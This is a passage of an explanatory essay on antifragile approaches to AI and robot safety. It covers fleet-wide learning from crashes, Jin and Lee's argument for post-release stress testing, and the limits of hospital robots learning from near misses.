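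Both approaches suit a system that learns in expected ways. A manufacturer can plan for its robots to learn detours without knowing which corridor will close. It can't describe in advance how they will change in response to a disturbance nobody foresaw, and supporters of antifragility value this kind of learning most. But it could decide in advance how to test any change before the robots use it.

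### When one crash improves a fleet

Burton and colleagues note that antifragility can be a goal for a single self-driving car or for a whole fleet. The two goals can conflict. Suppose each of 10,000 cars has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of crashing because of the same software fault. The manufacturer should expect ten crashes a year. If it corrects the fault in every car immediately after the first crash, it prevents about nine crashes in the first year alone. The crash makes the fleet safer but does not benefit the passengers in the car that crashed.

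Ghoroghi raises a similar problem about buildings, where a system may benefit overall by harming some of the people it serves. A manufacturer that calls its fleet antifragile should therefore report how many people were hurt while it learned. Sharing lessons across the fleet also means that a faulty correction would give all 10,000 cars the same new weakness at once. Trying the correction in 100 cars first limits the damage, though the people in and around those cars bear more of the risk.

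### The case for antifragile AI safety

In *Position: AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective*, Jin and Lee argue for seeking out disturbances in AI generally. They object to treating a system as safe once it has been tested before release, because attackers and users keep changing, developers' knowledge of the world is incomplete even when the world stays the same, and a system that never meets new challenges may lose its ability to handle them. They want "controlled exposures to rare events", monitoring for new attacks and safe stress tests to become standard practice after release. They would judge progress by whether the system's regret falls over time.

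Their mathematical argument concerns incomplete knowledge. A system picks the plan that looks best in its own model, which may not be the best plan in reality. They show that the resulting loss is at least

c − (δ + ε)

Here c is a lower bound on the error in the chosen plan's value, δ is the most by which that plan looks better than the truly best plan, and ε is the largest possible error in the truly best plan's value. The result applies when c > δ + ε.

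For example, a robot expects to make 22 deliveries an hour by going through the kitchen, but hot trolleys would reduce this to 12. It correctly expects 20 on its usual route. The error c is 10, δ is 2 and ε is 0, so the robot loses at least 8 deliveries an hour by choosing the kitchen. More training on old data won't help if that data never included a busy kitchen.

Jin and Lee conclude that catastrophic surprises are inevitable in complex AI systems, but the theorem they rely on proves only that they are possible. It shows that for any environment with at least three states and two steps, one can construct a mistaken model of that environment that leads to a catastrophic choice. Their practical evidence is more persuasive. They note, for example, that people often find new ways around a language model's safeguards within days of an update.

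They also disagree with sceptics who think regular updates are enough, because new weaknesses may appear faster than developers can fix them. They warn sceptics who would accept a fixed risk in return for simpler certification that rare events become likely over a long period. An event with a 1 in 10 chance each year has a 96% chance of happening at least once in 30 years. But they don't want antifragility to replace robustness, and accept that traditional robustness may be enough where conditions are stable and predictable.

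### When one failure is too many

A hospital robot can learn from blocked corridors, but no hospital would let it learn from accidents that injure patients. Although *Beyond Resilience* argues for antifragility, it holds that safety-critical systems can't be allowed to learn through unrestricted failure and puts human safety ahead of any gain.

*Position* agrees, and argues that systems can learn a great deal without a catastrophe. Engineers can use realistic simulations or isolated test sites, such as a hospital ward set aside for testing, and can release changes to a small group first. If a test is possible only on a live system, Jin and Lee want the users to consent and the system to have a fallback. Consent would be difficult to get in a hospital, where the robots share the corridors with visitors and unconscious patients.

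Near misses are especially useful because they are more common than accidents. If one close encounter in 300 ends in a collision, the robot has on average about 299 near misses to learn from before it first hits someone. Jin and Lee suggest adding near misses to the simulations that train later versions, though they warn that the records may contain private information. In a hospital, for example, footage of a near miss will often show a patient.

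A robot can learn only from near misses that it notices. If it passes within a centimetre of a patient its sensors did not detect, it records an ordinary trip. Staff might report the incident, or a second sensor might detect it, but the robot's own records will be least complete where its perception is worst. Near misses are also a poor guide to serious accidents that have different causes. The robot might learn nothing about battery fires from hundreds of near misses in crowded corridors.

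The reply is convincing for disturbances that engineers can simulate or that also occur in mild forms. It is weaker for disturbances that nobody foresaw and that are catastrophic the first time. For those, the hospital has to rely on protections that work whatever the cause, such as a low top speed, a bumper that cuts power to the motors and a stop button within reach of staff. If the learning software can't change these protections, the robot can experiment with its routes at much lower risk. However, a low top speed reduces deliveries even on days when nothing goes wrong.
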